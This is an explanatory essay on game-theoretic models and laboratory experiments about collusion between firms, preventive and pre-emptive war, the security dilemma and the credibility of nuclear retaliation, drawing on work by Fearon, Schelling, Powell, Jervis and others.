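To find out when cooperation can survive, Beviá and colleagues call a pair of outputs *bankruptcy-free* if neither firm makes a loss and neither can bankrupt the other without bankrupting itself.

In the example with costs of 10 and 20, no pair of outputs with both firms active is bankruptcy-free. The lower-cost firm can always push the price between 10 and 20, however little the higher-cost firm produces. Bankruptcy-free outputs become possible when a firm's average cost rises with its output, because flooding the market is then expensive for the attacker too.

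In one example, the price is 10 minus total output. The weaker firm's average cost equals its output, and the stronger firm's average cost is a fifth of its output. The bankruptcy-free outputs go up to 1.43 units for the weaker firm and 7.14 for the stronger. Suppose the weaker firm makes 1 unit at a cost of 1. To bankrupt it, the stronger firm must push the price below 1, which takes more than 8 units. These would cost more than 1.60 each, so the stronger firm would go bankrupt too.

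In ordinary competition, the weaker firm makes about 1.63 units, which is over its limit, and a sufficiently patient rival would ruin it. If the two firms instead choose the outputs that maximise their joint profit, the weaker firm makes about 0.71 units and its rival about 3.57, and neither can attack without ruining itself. Collusion is therefore safer for the weaker firm, because producing less keeps its costs low enough to survive a fall in the price.

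The modified folk theorem of Beviá and colleagues applies to two firms with rising average costs. If the firms are patient enough, they can sustain any bankruptcy-free outputs that give each of them more than a minimum profit. In the ordinary theory that minimum would be zero, because a rival can flood the market until a firm's best response is to produce nothing. But a firm that floods the market to punish another may bankrupt itself or leave itself open to ruin. The modified theorem therefore sets the minimum using only punishments that stay within the bankruptcy-free limits. In the example, the minimum is about 1.02 for the weaker firm and 15.31 for the stronger. Patient firms can therefore sustain the outputs that maximise joint profit, which give them 3.57 and 17.86.

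They do so by threatening a limited punishment, much like Fudenberg and Maskin's. If either firm breaks the agreement, both produce at their upper limits for a fixed number of rounds, earning no profit but staying in business. Here the punishment must also never give either firm a chance to eliminate the other.

The theorem does not contradict Wiseman's. He assumes that a firm can always start a war that it might survive and its rivals might lose. That assumption fails at bankruptcy-free outputs, where an attacker is sure to go bankrupt along with its victim. This certainty depends on firms having no savings. An attacker with savings could bear a loss for a round or two while a poorer rival went under, as the Union Line did, so outputs that are safe in the model would not be safe against it.

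With two very patient firms, collusion is generally stable only at outputs where neither can bankrupt the other, because a firm that can eliminate its rival will do so. Beviá and colleagues found that three firms can sometimes collude even at outputs where one could ruin another, if they all expect the two survivors to compete so fiercely that eliminating the third would not be worth it. A merger from three firms to two would remove that deterrent, because a firm that eliminated its only rival would have the market to itself.

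## Why can caring more about the future make fighting more likely?

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting brings a gain today and a loss later, so a player who cares more about the future has more reason to cooperate. In war, the losses usually come first and any gains for the winner come later. If victory removes the opponent for good, patient players are more willing to fight than impatient ones because they give more weight to those later gains.

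Wiseman's price wars had this timing too, but they depended on the firms' fortunes rising and falling. In *Conflict without Misperception or Incomplete Information*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) modeled two sides that are equally strong and not mistaken about each other. Both can still prefer war to peace, and the more the future matters to them, the more destruction they will accept.

### A war that saves on guns

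Each side divides its resources between weapons ("guns") and useful goods ("butter"). The two sides then either fight over all the butter or agree on how to share it. In a war, a side's chance of winning equals its share of all the guns. The winner takes the surviving butter, a share φ of the total.

If there is only one period, both sides do better by settling. Suppose they have equal numbers of guns and 100 units of butter between them, and a war would destroy a fifth of the butter (φ = 0.8). Each side would have an even chance of winning the remaining 80 units, so war would give it 40 on average, compared with 50 from an equal split.

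The sides still need guns when they settle, because guns determine how they share the butter. Each side can insist on what it would expect to get from a war, and the two then split equally what they save by not fighting. In equilibrium, each side spends φ/(1 + φ) of its resources on guns and the rest on butter. At φ = 0.8, 44 percent goes to guns. If a war would destroy nearly everything, guns add little to a side's bargaining position, so the sides buy few.

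We can add a second period with weight γ relative to the first. Each side starts it with whatever resources it had left after the first, so the damage from a war lasts. A war also removes the loser, so the winner can stop buying guns and turn all its resources into butter, whereas after a settlement both sides have to arm again.

For each unit of butter at stake in the first period, a war leaves φ now and φ later, worth φ(1 + γ) in total. A settlement leaves 1 now and 1/(1 + φ) later. Equally strong sides can expect half of the total in either case, so both prefer war when

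φ(1 + γ) > 1 + γ/(1 + φ).

With 100 units at stake, φ = 0.8 and γ = 1, war is worth 160 units in total and settlement about 155.6, so each side expects 80 from fighting and 77.8 from settling. The war destroys 20 units in each period, but it saves the 44 units that the two sides would otherwise spend on guns in the second period.

The weight γ can be greater than 1 if the second period stands for all later rounds. With a discount factor of δ, those rounds together weigh δ/(1 − δ) times as much as the present one.

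| Weight of the future (γ) | Corresponding δ | Both sides prefer war if it destroys less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 22% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 32% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 35% |
| no limit | close to 1 | 38% |

The last row shows the limiting case, in which only the second period matters. War then leaves φ and settlement leaves 1/(1 + φ), and these are equal at φ ≈ 0.618. When war is more destructive, the winner gets less, and settlement leaves more because the sides buy fewer guns. Neither side therefore prefers a war that destroys more than about 38 percent, however much the future counts.

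The model assigns defeat a payoff of zero and values an even chance of 160 units at 80. Risk-averse sides, or sides that consider their own destruction worse than having no butter, would settle in some cases where the model predicts war.

### Split or flip

The ceiling also depends on the damage being permanent. In the McBride and Skaperdas example where each side spends 30 points on arms and is left with 20 under peace, a war destroys 30 of the 100 points at stake, but all 100 are available again in the next round. In the first round of a war, the winner gets 40 points and the loser loses 30, for an average of 5. After that, the winner gets 100 points a round, for an average of 50.

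Fighting therefore leaves each side 15 points worse off on average in the first round and 30 points better off in every later round. It is worthwhile if the sides can expect more than half a later round, which means a δ above 1/3. Even if the war destroyed the entire prize in the first round, fighting would be worthwhile at any δ above 0.625.

McBride and Skaperdas tested this game on 72 people in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles. Without mentioning war, they asked each person to choose "split" or "flip". If both partners chose to split, they shared the prize in every round. If either chose to flip, the computer picked a winner at random. After each round, the computer also decided at random whether the match would continue. Each person chose only once per match and had a new partner for the next one.

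| Chance of another round | Average points if both split | Average points if either flips | How often people chose to flip | Pairs that stayed at peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

The theory predicts the large jump between 0 and 0.5. Between 0.5 and 0.75, the average gain from flipping rose from 15 points to 75, but people flipped only slightly more often, and the difference could easily be due to chance. When there was no future, people still chose to flip more than a quarter of the time, even though flipping lost them 15 points on average. Since one flip was enough to cause a conflict, about half of those pairs ended up in one.

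Of the 72 people, 39 followed the predicted pattern, flipping more often at both of the higher chances of another round than when the chance was 0. Five never flipped and three always did. Afterwards, 52 people said that a higher chance of another round had made them more likely to flip, and explained why. Of these, 35 had followed the predicted pattern, compared with 4 of the other 20. The effect seems to depend on people understanding the game, although some may have worked out their explanation only when asked.

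The experiment left no room for reciprocity, because a pair that chose to split was committed to peace for the whole match and could not build trust or retaliate. The players also could not disarm. If they could have, peace would have given each of them 50 points a round, the same as war gave on average after its first round, so fighting would only have destroyed 30 points. McBride and Skaperdas defend ruling out disarmament by pointing out that hardly any states are completely disarmed.

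They also show that when sides choose their own level of arms, a longer future leads them to buy more, because the winner stands to gain more. With the experiment's prize and destruction, and with weapons as effective as their model allows, each side would spend 17.5 points on arms at δ = 0, 42.5 at δ = 0.5 and 92.5 at δ = 0.75. At δ = 0.75, the two sides together would spend nearly twice the prize. The experiment fixed arms spending at 30 points, so at the higher probabilities it understated what peace would cost if the sides could choose their own arms.

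### When more weapons make a worse war

In that game, a war destroys the same amount however heavily the sides have armed. Smith, Houser and colleagues considered this unrealistic, since a fight with tanks and missiles destroys more than a fight with fists. For *The Costs of Conflict* (2014), they had 108 people at George Mason University play a version in which each player could first buy up to 5 units of arms at 10 points each. After seeing how many the other had bought, each player chose whether to share a 100-point prize or fight over it. Players with more arms got a larger share in peace and had a better chance of winning a fight. Each round had a 75 percent chance of being followed by another, so the expected total was four rounds.

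In one version, a fight permanently destroyed 10 points of the prize. In another, it permanently destroyed 10 points for every unit of arms that either player had bought. Suppose both players buy two units, so a fight destroys 10 points in the first version and 40 in the second. Over four rounds, sharing is worth 120 points to each player. Fighting is worth 160 on average in the first version and 100 in the second.

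People chose to fight 72 percent of the time when the destruction was fixed and 37.5 percent of the time when it grew with arms. Smith and colleagues report that cooperation rose by nearly a third, meaning about 32 percentage points, so it more than doubled.

However, the comparison changed both how much a fight destroyed and whether destruction depended on arms. When destruction grew with arms, players bought about three units each, so a typical fight destroyed around 60 points instead of 10. The results show that people fight less when fighting destroys much more, but we can't tell from them whether the link between arms and destruction had an effect of its own.

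Smith and colleagues also raised the price of arms to 30 points a unit. When destruction grew with arms, people bought fewer units (an average of 2.0 instead of 3.0) and chose to fight more often (55 percent of the time instead of 37.5 percent). Expensive arms raise the cost of an armed peace, and having fewer of them makes a fight less destructive. When destruction was fixed, the higher price made no clear difference. Losses were common when arms were expensive, and the experimenters rounded any loss in a match up to zero, which may have encouraged risk-taking.

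### A promise that a rising state will not keep

In the cases so far, two equally strong sides fought to escape the cost of arming. Patience can also lead to war when arms cost nothing but one side expects to become weaker. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explains such *preventive wars* by a *commitment problem*: both sides would prefer some agreement to war, but at least one would later have a reason to break it, and nobody can enforce it.

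Suppose states A and B divide a prize worth 1 in every round. A makes the offers, and B can accept or go to war. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize forever, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.2. A's chance of winning is 30 percent now but will be 70 percent from the next round on.

With δ = 0.7, B can expect about 2.13 in total from attacking now. If B waits, A can give it at most the entire prize this round. From the next round on, A will be strong enough to leave B only 0.24 a round, which is just enough to stop B from fighting. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.56, so B attacks.

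A permanent agreement giving B 0.65 and A 0.35 a round would be better for both than a war. B would get about 2.17 in total, and A would get 1.17 instead of the 0.8 it can expect from a war. But once A has grown strong, it can demand 0.76 a round, and B's best option will be to accept. B knows this in advance, so it can't rely on A's promise to stick to 0.35, even if both states are sincere when they make the agreement.

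With δ = 0.3, attacking is worth 0.8 to B and waiting up to 1.07. A can then keep the peace by giving B about 0.73 of the prize in the first round. In general, if A's chance of winning rises from p₁ to p₂ and a war costs B an amount c, B attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

A higher δ raises the left side and lowers the right. In the example, the two sides are equal at δ = 0.5, so B attacks if it cares more about the future than that. Nothing in the calculation requires B to think that A will attack it later. Fearon stresses that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. (Attacking for fear of being attacked is a different problem.)

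Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who argued that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. A stronger Russia might never have attacked Germany or Austria-Hungary, but it could have followed a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, and no one could have enforced a Russian promise not to. This fear made German leaders more willing to risk a war, but Fearon does not think it caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia.

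Sometimes the concession that would keep the peace would itself shift the balance of power. In 1939, Stalin wanted some tiny Finnish islands that he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the same condition underlies many such cases. Because fighting destroys something, peace always leaves the two sides with a surplus over what they could get by war. If the shift in power from one round to the next is larger than that surplus, the rising side cannot credibly offer enough to prevent a war, whatever the bargaining procedure. In the example with δ = 0.7, the surplus is 0.4, the combined cost of the war. State A could get 0.8 by fighting now or 2.13 by fighting in the next round, which is worth about 1.49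 today. The shift is therefore 0.69, well above the surplus. With δ = 0.3, the shift is only about 0.01.

Powell treats the cost of arming as a separate cause of war, because a state may find it cheaper to try to eliminate a threat than to deter it forever. The cause affects whether a payment could prevent the war. In the example of decline, B would need 1.57 in the first round to be willing to wait, but the prize is only 1. If A could borrow the other 0.57 against its future gains, it could pay B to wait and still do better than in a war. No such payment would help between McBride and Skaperdas's equally armed sides. At δ = 0.75, peace is worth 160 points to the two sides together and war is worth 310, so neither has enough to compensate the other for keeping the peace.

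Better information would not prevent either kind of war. Powell notes that Britain fought in 1939 after becoming more certain of Hitler's aims, because it was unwilling to satisfy them. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states competing to build artificial superintelligence, and argues that there is a significant risk that one would attack before a rival succeeded.

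### Turning down a generous offer

Political scientists have found it hard to test these ideas on real wars because they cannot easily measure how much leaders care about the future. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) therefore had students play Fearon's game for money, using the same numbers as in the example. The chance of another round was 0.3 for 36 students and 0.7 for another 36. Each student played all 11 others in their session, then played them all again.

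In theory, a player in B's position should accept a first offer of 0.73 when the future is short and reject every first offer when it is long. The figures below show how often players actually rejected the first offer.

| | Short future (δ = 0.3) | Long future (δ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, both times through | 53% | 58% |
| All offers, second time through | 51% | 63% |
| Offers of 0.7 or more, both times through | 31% | 53% |
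| Offers of 0.7 or more, second time through | 35% | 61% |

Across all offers, the effect is weak. The 5-point difference could easily be due to chance, and the evidence for the 12-point difference is only suggestive. The effect is weak perhaps partly because opponents often rejected the stingy offers made by players with a short future, which averaged 0.56 the first time through and 0.63 the second. Among offers of 0.7 or more, where the theory predicts the sharpest contrast, the difference is large and unlikely to be due to chance.

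Players' choices also moved closer to the theory's predictions with practice, but even in the second half of the experiment they accepted 39 percent of the generous offers that they should have rejected. Like the split-or-flip experiment, Tingley's supports the direction of the effect much better than its predicted size.

### Most wars end before either side is gone

In all these models, a war removes the loser for good. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, object that such endings are very rare. By their count, 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended short of total military victory. If an unenforceable promise caused a war, the theory should also explain how the fighting solved that problem, because if the sides can make peace while the problem remains, it is hard to see why they had to fight.

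War can be attractive even when it rarely eliminates the loser. Suppose a fight in the split-or-flip game removes the loser only with probability q, and otherwise the two sides go back to sharing the prize under arms. Fighting is the better choice when q is greater than (1 − δ)/(2δ), which is one in six at δ = 0.75. If q were 36 percent, the share of wars in the count that ended in total victory, fighting would be the better choice at any δ above about 0.58.

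But after an indecisive fight, the sides are back where they started and have the same reason to fight again, so they would continue until one of them was gone. The calculation can explain why a war starts, but not why most wars end in an agreement.

In Leventoğlu and Slantchev's solution, a war is a series of battles with chances to negotiate in between. A settlement lasts only if neither side would gain from a surprise attack right afterward. When both sides are rich, the possible winnings make such an attack too tempting. Each battle uses up resources, until so little is left to win that the threat of a few more battles deters a surprise attack.

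In the main example, the sides start with 30 units each and dispute a prize of 12. Every battle uses up 1 unit from each side and has an 18 percent chance of making one side collapse. If both survive 12 battles, they make peace. By then the total, including the prize, has fallen from 72 units to 48, so an equal split gives each side 24. Either side would have been better off giving up the prize at the start and keeping its 30 units.

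The two sides could make peace after five battles if each could convincingly threaten to fight to the end. Neither can, because both know they will want to settle after the twelfth. Because they expect to settle then, the war they can threaten is shorter and less damaging, and therefore a weaker deterrent.

The example shows that sides with full information can fight and then settle, but it does not match how real wars usually end. With an 18 percent chance of collapse in each battle, both sides survive all 12 battles only about 9 percent of the time. In the other 91 percent, one side is eliminated, an outcome that Leventoğlu and Slantchev considered too rare to explain how real wars end.

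## When does the fear of a decisive blow lead each side to strike first?

In the wars described so far, such as a declining state's preventive war, at least one side preferred fighting to any peace it could count on. But two sides that would both rather live in peace can also end up fighting if each fears that the other is about to attack. The economist Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether such fears could lead two rational players into a war that neither wanted.

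*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) describes a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on. Either may then fire in self-defence. Business partners who suspect each other of planning to run off with the firm's money are in the same position. So are criminals under police pressure. A gang may kill members who might talk, and those members may talk to save themselves.

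### How small a risk is enough

Suppose two sides choose at the same moment whether to hold back or strike. The payoffs are for the side that chooses the row:

| | The other holds back | The other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | −100 |
| Strike | 6 | −60 |

Peace is the best result for both sides, so game theorists call this a *stag hunt* rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them can leave to catch a smaller animal alone. Neither side gains by striking if it expects the other to hold back, or by holding back if it expects the other to strike, so peace and mutual attack are both Nash equilibria.

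Let p be the chance that the other side strikes. Holding back is worth 10(1 − p) − 100p on average, and striking is worth 6(1 − p) − 60p. Holding back is at least as good when

4(1 − p) ≥ 40p,

which means that p is at most 1/11, or about 9 percent. A side that strikes a peaceful rival gives up only 4 points, while a side that holds back against an attacker loses 40 points more than it had to. If V is the value of peace, F the payoff from striking a side that holds back, W the payoff when both strike and S the payoff from being struck while holding back, the limit is

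p ≤ (V − F)/[(V − F) + (W − S)].

| Change to the example | Holding back is best if the chance of attack is at most |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| Being struck while holding back costs 1,000 | 0.4% |
| Peace is worth 50 | 52% |
| Striking a side that holds back gives −60, because it always notices in time to fight | 64% |
| Both striking costs each side 100 | 100% |

When a side that is struck loses 1,000, it would hold back only if it were at least 99.6 percent sure that its rival would too, and governments are rarely that sure about each other. In the last row, a side that is attacked loses 100 whether or not it strikes too. Striking gives no protection, so fear of an attack, however strong, is no reason to strike.

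The *first-strike advantage* is how much better it is to attack first than to be attacked. In the original example, it is 106 points (6 against −100). A frightened side can't count on all of it, because the rival may already be launching its own attack. Striking then saves only 40 points, and this smaller amount sets the limit.

If striking a side that held back were worth more than 10, striking would be better whatever the other side did. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and greed would be enough to start a war even without fear.

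### Hungry hunters and strong walls

Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, a problem Jervis calls the *security dilemma*. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but such a navy could also seize German colonies and trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet of its own, the British believed it was meant for use against them. Jervis thinks they were right but overlooked the threat their own navy posed to Germany.

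He argues that the dilemma depends mainly on how much a side would lose if it were exploited. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today may chase the rabbit even if he trusts his companions and prefers venison. States are usually harder to destroy than people, so they can be more relaxed. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could treat small wars on the Continent calmly because it had time to stop an aggressor after its intentions became clear. Austria had strong neighbors on all sides and would have been in grave danger if it had waited that long, so it claimed a right to interfere in their affairs early.

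Reducing what people lose by moving last can therefore keep them from moving first. A proposal in the 1970s called for guaranteeing white Rhodesians a fair price for their property if they left the country. Jervis expected the guarantee to persuade more of them to stay, because they would no longer have to fear being the last to get out.

The balance between offence and defence has two parts. The first is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces for attack, which mostly affects arms races. The second is whether the forces a state already has do better by attacking or by waiting, which matters most in a crisis. If attacking is better, almost any response to a crisis makes war more likely. If defending is better, a state that fears an attack can prepare to defend itself without threatening anyone.

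Beliefs about this balance can be wrong. Bismarck's wars were quick, fairly cheap and decisive, and Jervis says observers made the common error of expecting the next wars to be the same. Governments looked for permanent allies and sharply raised their arms budgets in response to one another. When war came in 1914, defence proved so strong that Britain and France found it very hard to push the German army out of France.

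### Does suspicion feed on itself?

Schelling found that calculating players who know the basic risks do not get into the spiral that the burglar story suggests, in which a small suspicion grows with every round of "he thinks that I think". He supposed that each side has a known chance of attacking when it should not, for example because its leaders are irrational or somebody makes a mistake. If that chance is 8 percent on each side in the example above, both hold back. Each can see that the other's fear is too small to make it strike, so further layers of suspicion give neither side more reason to attack.

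Suppose that side B has a 10 percent chance of attacking when it should not and side A has none. Holding back is worth −1 to A and striking is worth −0.6, so A prefers to strike. B can work this out and strikes as well, because −60 is better than −100, so war is certain. A wanted to strike to gain 0.4 points but ends up 59 points worse off than if both had decided to hold back. Schelling concluded that the risk of attack either stays at its original level or jumps to certainty.

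A would be better off if it couldn't surprise B. It would then hold back unless the chance of attack was above 64 percent, and B would have no reason to fear A. Schelling compares the two sides to distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on the firm's vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business.

He also considered a version in which the sides take turns, with a small chance of an irrational attack on every turn. Suppose peace is worth 10 if it lasts to the end, and a side that attacks on its turn catches the other waiting and gets 6. Waiting is then better only if the total chance of a later attack is at most 3.6 percent. If a rival has a 1 percent chance of attacking on each turn, the total exceeds that limit after four turns, so in a game that long, whoever moves first attacks at once. More rounds to come give a dangerous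 rival more chances to attack, whereas in an ordinary repeated game they give players more reason to cooperate.

Gradual spirals do occur if people act out of nervousness rather than calculation. Suppose each side's chance of attacking is 4 percent plus half the chance it assigns to an attack by the other. The two chances settle at 8 percent. If each side instead adds three quarters of the other's chance, they settle at 16 percent, which is high enough that even a calm side would strike. Governments can produce the same effect without nervousness if they require less evidence of an incoming attack as they become more afraid.

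### Waiting to see what the other side does

In their survey of conflict and imperfect information, *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) analyze a similar game. Each side may be a normal player, who prefers peace, or a bad one, who always attacks. Peace is possible only if neither side puts the chance that the other is bad above the limit. If one side mistrusts the other that much, peace fails even when the mistrustful side is itself known to be normal.

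Peace is more likely if one side moves first and the other can watch and respond. With the payoffs above, a first mover that strikes gets −60, because the other side strikes back. It therefore holds back as long as the chance that the other side is bad is below 64 percent, up from 9 percent. Below that limit, mutual attack is no longer an equilibrium, so two normal sides cannot end up at war just because each expects it. If the second side mistakes a peaceful move for an attack 10 percent of the time and strikes in response, the limit falls only to about 60 percent.

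Jervis had likewise argued that a state can wait for the other to move before choosing if it can survive being cheated or attacked. A decisive blow takes that option away, because a side that waits may have nothing left to respond with. The improvement from 9 to 64 percent therefore depends on having forces that can survive a first strike.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd concluded from a model of a single encounter that wars between two sides that only want security should make up a small share of conflicts, especially when information is good. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that this need not be true of long relationships, in which a single misread action can set off an extended conflict. Mistrust can also last a long time, and they cite research showing that members of African ethnic groups that slave traders raided heavily are still less trusting today.

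### Weapons that deter and weapons that frighten

Schelling's calculating players avoid a spiral because each side knows the risks and knows that the other does too. In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008) show what happens when this shared knowledge is slightly imperfect. In their model, two groups decide in every round whether to stay peaceful or attack. The first attack ends the peace for good, and each group then receives F, W or S, depending on who attacked. The value of permanent peace, V, is the payoff from one peaceful round divided by (1 − δ).

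They separate two motives for war. The *predatory* motive, F − V, is what a group gains by attacking a peaceful neighbor. The *pre-emptive* motive, W − S, is what it gains by attacking a neighbor that is also attacking. If both groups know exactly what peace is worth, only the predatory motive matters, and peace can last whenever V is at least as large as F. In that case, more weapons on both sides always help keep the peace, because they make even a successful surprise attack more damaging to the attacker. Grim trigger works the same way, since a harsher punishment is a better deterrent.

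Now suppose each group has its own, slightly inaccurate estimate of what peace is worth at the moment. A group with a very low estimate attacks. A group with a slightly higher one would like to keep the peace, but it knows that the other's estimate may be low enough to make it attack, so it attacks as well. The same reasoning then applies to a group with a slightly higher estimate still. It stops only at the point where a group would hold back even if it thought the other equally likely to attack or not. For two equally strong groups, peace therefore requires

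V − F > W − S,

and this remains true however accurate the estimates become, as long as they are not perfect. In the original example, the left side is 4 and the right side is 40, so peace breaks down. It would have to be worth more than 46, not 10, to survive.

More weapons make every kind of war worse, but by different amounts. The first two columns of numbers below show a surprise attacker's payoff and the payoff when both sides attack. The numbers are illustrative, and the middle row is the original example.

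| Weapons on both sides | F | W | S | Peace must be worth more than F + W − S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 7 | −3 | −5 | 9 |
| Destructive | 6 | −60 | −100 | 46 |
| Overwhelming | −990 | −995 | −1,000 | −985 |

If peace is worth 10, it survives in the first and last rows but not in the second. From the first row to the second, the attacker's payoff falls by 1 point and the victim's by 95, so the weapons make each side much more afraid of being attacked but do little to deter it from attacking. In the last row, attacking first barely changes a group's fate, so there is little reason to do it.

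Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that this could explain why many people credit nuclear weapons with preventing the Cold War from becoming open war but blame semi-automatic rifles for fuelling civil wars in Africa. They do not test this explanation, which depends on enormous arsenals leaving little to gain from a pre-emptive attack. If a nuclear strike could destroy the other side's missiles on the ground, W − S would be huge, and nuclear weapons would be more destabilising than rifles.

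Unequal strength can help to keep the peace in this model. Suppose peace is worth 10 to each of two groups. The strong group gets 8 from a surprise attack, 7 if both attack and 6 if the other surprises it, while the weak group gets −90, −95 and −96. Each gains only 1 point by pre-empting an attack, because the strong group wins and the weak one loses in any case. For unequal groups, the condition is that the product of their values of V − F must exceed the product of their values of W − S, and here 2 × 100 is far more than 1 × 1. But the weak group must still be able to do enough damage that the strong group prefers peace to conquest. If the strong group could get 11 from a surprise attack, it would attack out of greed.

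Reducing the punishment for war can also help keep the peace, which the ordinary theory of reciprocity would not predict. Suppose outsiders promise to stop any war some time after it begins. This raises F from 6 to 8, W from −60 to −29 and S from −100 to −30. With perfect knowledge, the promise would only make attacking more tempting. With slightly imperfect knowledge, it means that peace must be worth more than 9 rather than more than 46, because a victim has less to fear. The promise does not always help, and it can backfire if victims could have retaliated effectively on their own.

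### People who strike for nothing

It is rarely clear from a war whether the attacker acted from fear or greed, but experimenters can separate the two motives by making attacks unprofitable. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) had pairs of people build up earnings over many rounds. In any round, a player could "deactivate" the other, who then lost all earnings so far, earned much less from then on and could no longer strike back. The attacker gained no money, so the only material reason to strike was protection.

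Up to 80 percent of players struck, according to *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019). Abbink and de Haan compared four versions of the game to separate spite, fear of spite and trust. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it, so players were protecting themselves mostly from others who were doing the same. Mutual trust considerably reduced the hostility.

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, designed a separate game in which neither player had any incentive to attack. The possibility that the other would attack was enough to make a significant proportion of people strike first. They were no more likely to strike members of another group than members of their own, but the experimenters had formed these groups on a trivial basis, and the result may differ for real enemies. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) describes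 a further experiment with this game. Among its 176 participants, fear rather than spite led people to accept a small loss to impose a larger one on an opponent.

Spite does appear in other experiments. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews games in which people can pay to destroy someone else's money for no material gain. Some do so even when the design removes the usual strategic reasons. Fear of spite can therefore be rational, and when the limit is 9 percent or 0.4 percent, a few spiteful people are enough to justify a strike.

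These experiments show that fear can be enough to cause an attack, but not that it is a stronger motive than greed, which they exclude by design. In the split-or-flip experiment, by contrast, people could flip for gain but not for protection. The stakes and rules differ too much between the two kinds of experiment to compare how often people attacked.

Abbink and colleagues added an arms race to the first-strike game. In each of 12 rounds, players earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" for a dollar. A strike cost 1.50 dollars. If the attacker had more rockets, the victim lost all past lottery earnings and 90 percent of future ones. If the two had equal numbers, both suffered this loss, and if the attacker had fewer, only the attacker did.

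A player who is ahead after six rounds, with lotteries paying about $2.50 a round, would lose about $28.50 if struck. Paying $1.50 to strike first is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a later attack is above roughly 5 percent. But staying ahead by buying a rocket in each remaining round would cost $6. Striking first can thus provide safety and also save money on weapons, a second motive that Abbink and colleagues acknowledge.

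Players struck much less often when they could not see how many rockets their opponent had, since they could not be sure of surviving their own attack, but they did not buy significantly fewer rockets. Strikes became much more common when one player started half a rocket ahead, so that the two could never be equal.

This last result is compatible with the claim that unequal strength can keep the peace. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, inequality helps only if the weaker side can still hurt an attacker. The weaker player in the experiment could not, so the experiment tested the kind of inequality that the model also predicts is dangerous.

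In another version, the players earned their money by bargaining with each other, and a strike ended the bargaining. This made them less likely to attack, as one would expect when a survivor needs its partner, but it did not necessarily stop them from spending on rockets.

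## Does the threat of a final retaliation keep the peace?

As in the rocket experiment, striking first makes the attacker safe only if the victim can't destroy the attacker in return. If the victim can, irreversibility seems to favour peace, because no penalty for attacking is heavier than the ruin of both sides.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made a strong version of this argument. According to *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, he held that the probability of war between nuclear rivals "approaches zero" as the cost of war rises. Theorists who share this view see accidents as the gravest remaining danger. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, calls the absence of direct war between great powers the defining feature of international politics since 1945.

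### How likely retaliation has to be

Suppose the two sides get these points per round:

| | Attacker | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3 | 3 |
| Attack, and the victim yields | 4 | 1 |
| Attack, and the victim retaliates | 0 | 0 |

Let c be the chance that the victim retaliates. A very patient attacker can ignore what it gains in the round of the attack itself, so attacking is worth 4(1 − c) a round on average. Peace is better when

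4(1 − c) < 3,

which means that c is above 1/4.

If the attacker also collects the 5 points of a successful betrayal before any retaliation arrives, c must exceed (2 − δ)/(4δ). The threshold is 31 percent at δ = 0.9 and 75 percent at δ = 0.5. Patience makes peace easier to keep here, unlike in the wars for a permanent prize. If retaliation is certain, it deters any attacker with δ above 0.4, including some who would defect against grim trigger.

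A much less certain threat can also deter an attacker if ruin is worse. If ruin is worth −100 instead of 0, a chance of retaliation just under 1 percent is enough to deter a very patient attacker. Waltz's argument therefore doesn't require retaliation to be certain.

### Why would the victim retaliate?

The victim decides whether to retaliate only after the attack, when yielding earns 1 point a round and retaliating earns nothing. If the attacker knows this, it expects the victim to yield, so it attacks. Powell (2003) raises this problem in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, asking how a state can credibly threaten a penalty that would lead to its own destruction.

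The peaceful outcome is still a Nash equilibrium. If the victim plans to retaliate, the attacker does best to hold back, and if the attacker holds back, the victim loses nothing by having the plan. Game theorists rule out such equilibria with a stricter test called *subgame perfection*, which the economist Reinhard Selten developed. It requires each player's plan to be the best available from every point in the game onward, including points the players never expect to reach. Once an attack has happened, retaliating is no longer the victim's best choice, so the only subgame-perfect outcome is that the attacker attacks and the victim yields.

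Grim trigger and Fudenberg and Maskin's limited punishments are credible because a player who failed to carry them out would end up worse off. But after a decisive blow, there may be no later rounds in which anyone could punish the victim for not retaliating.

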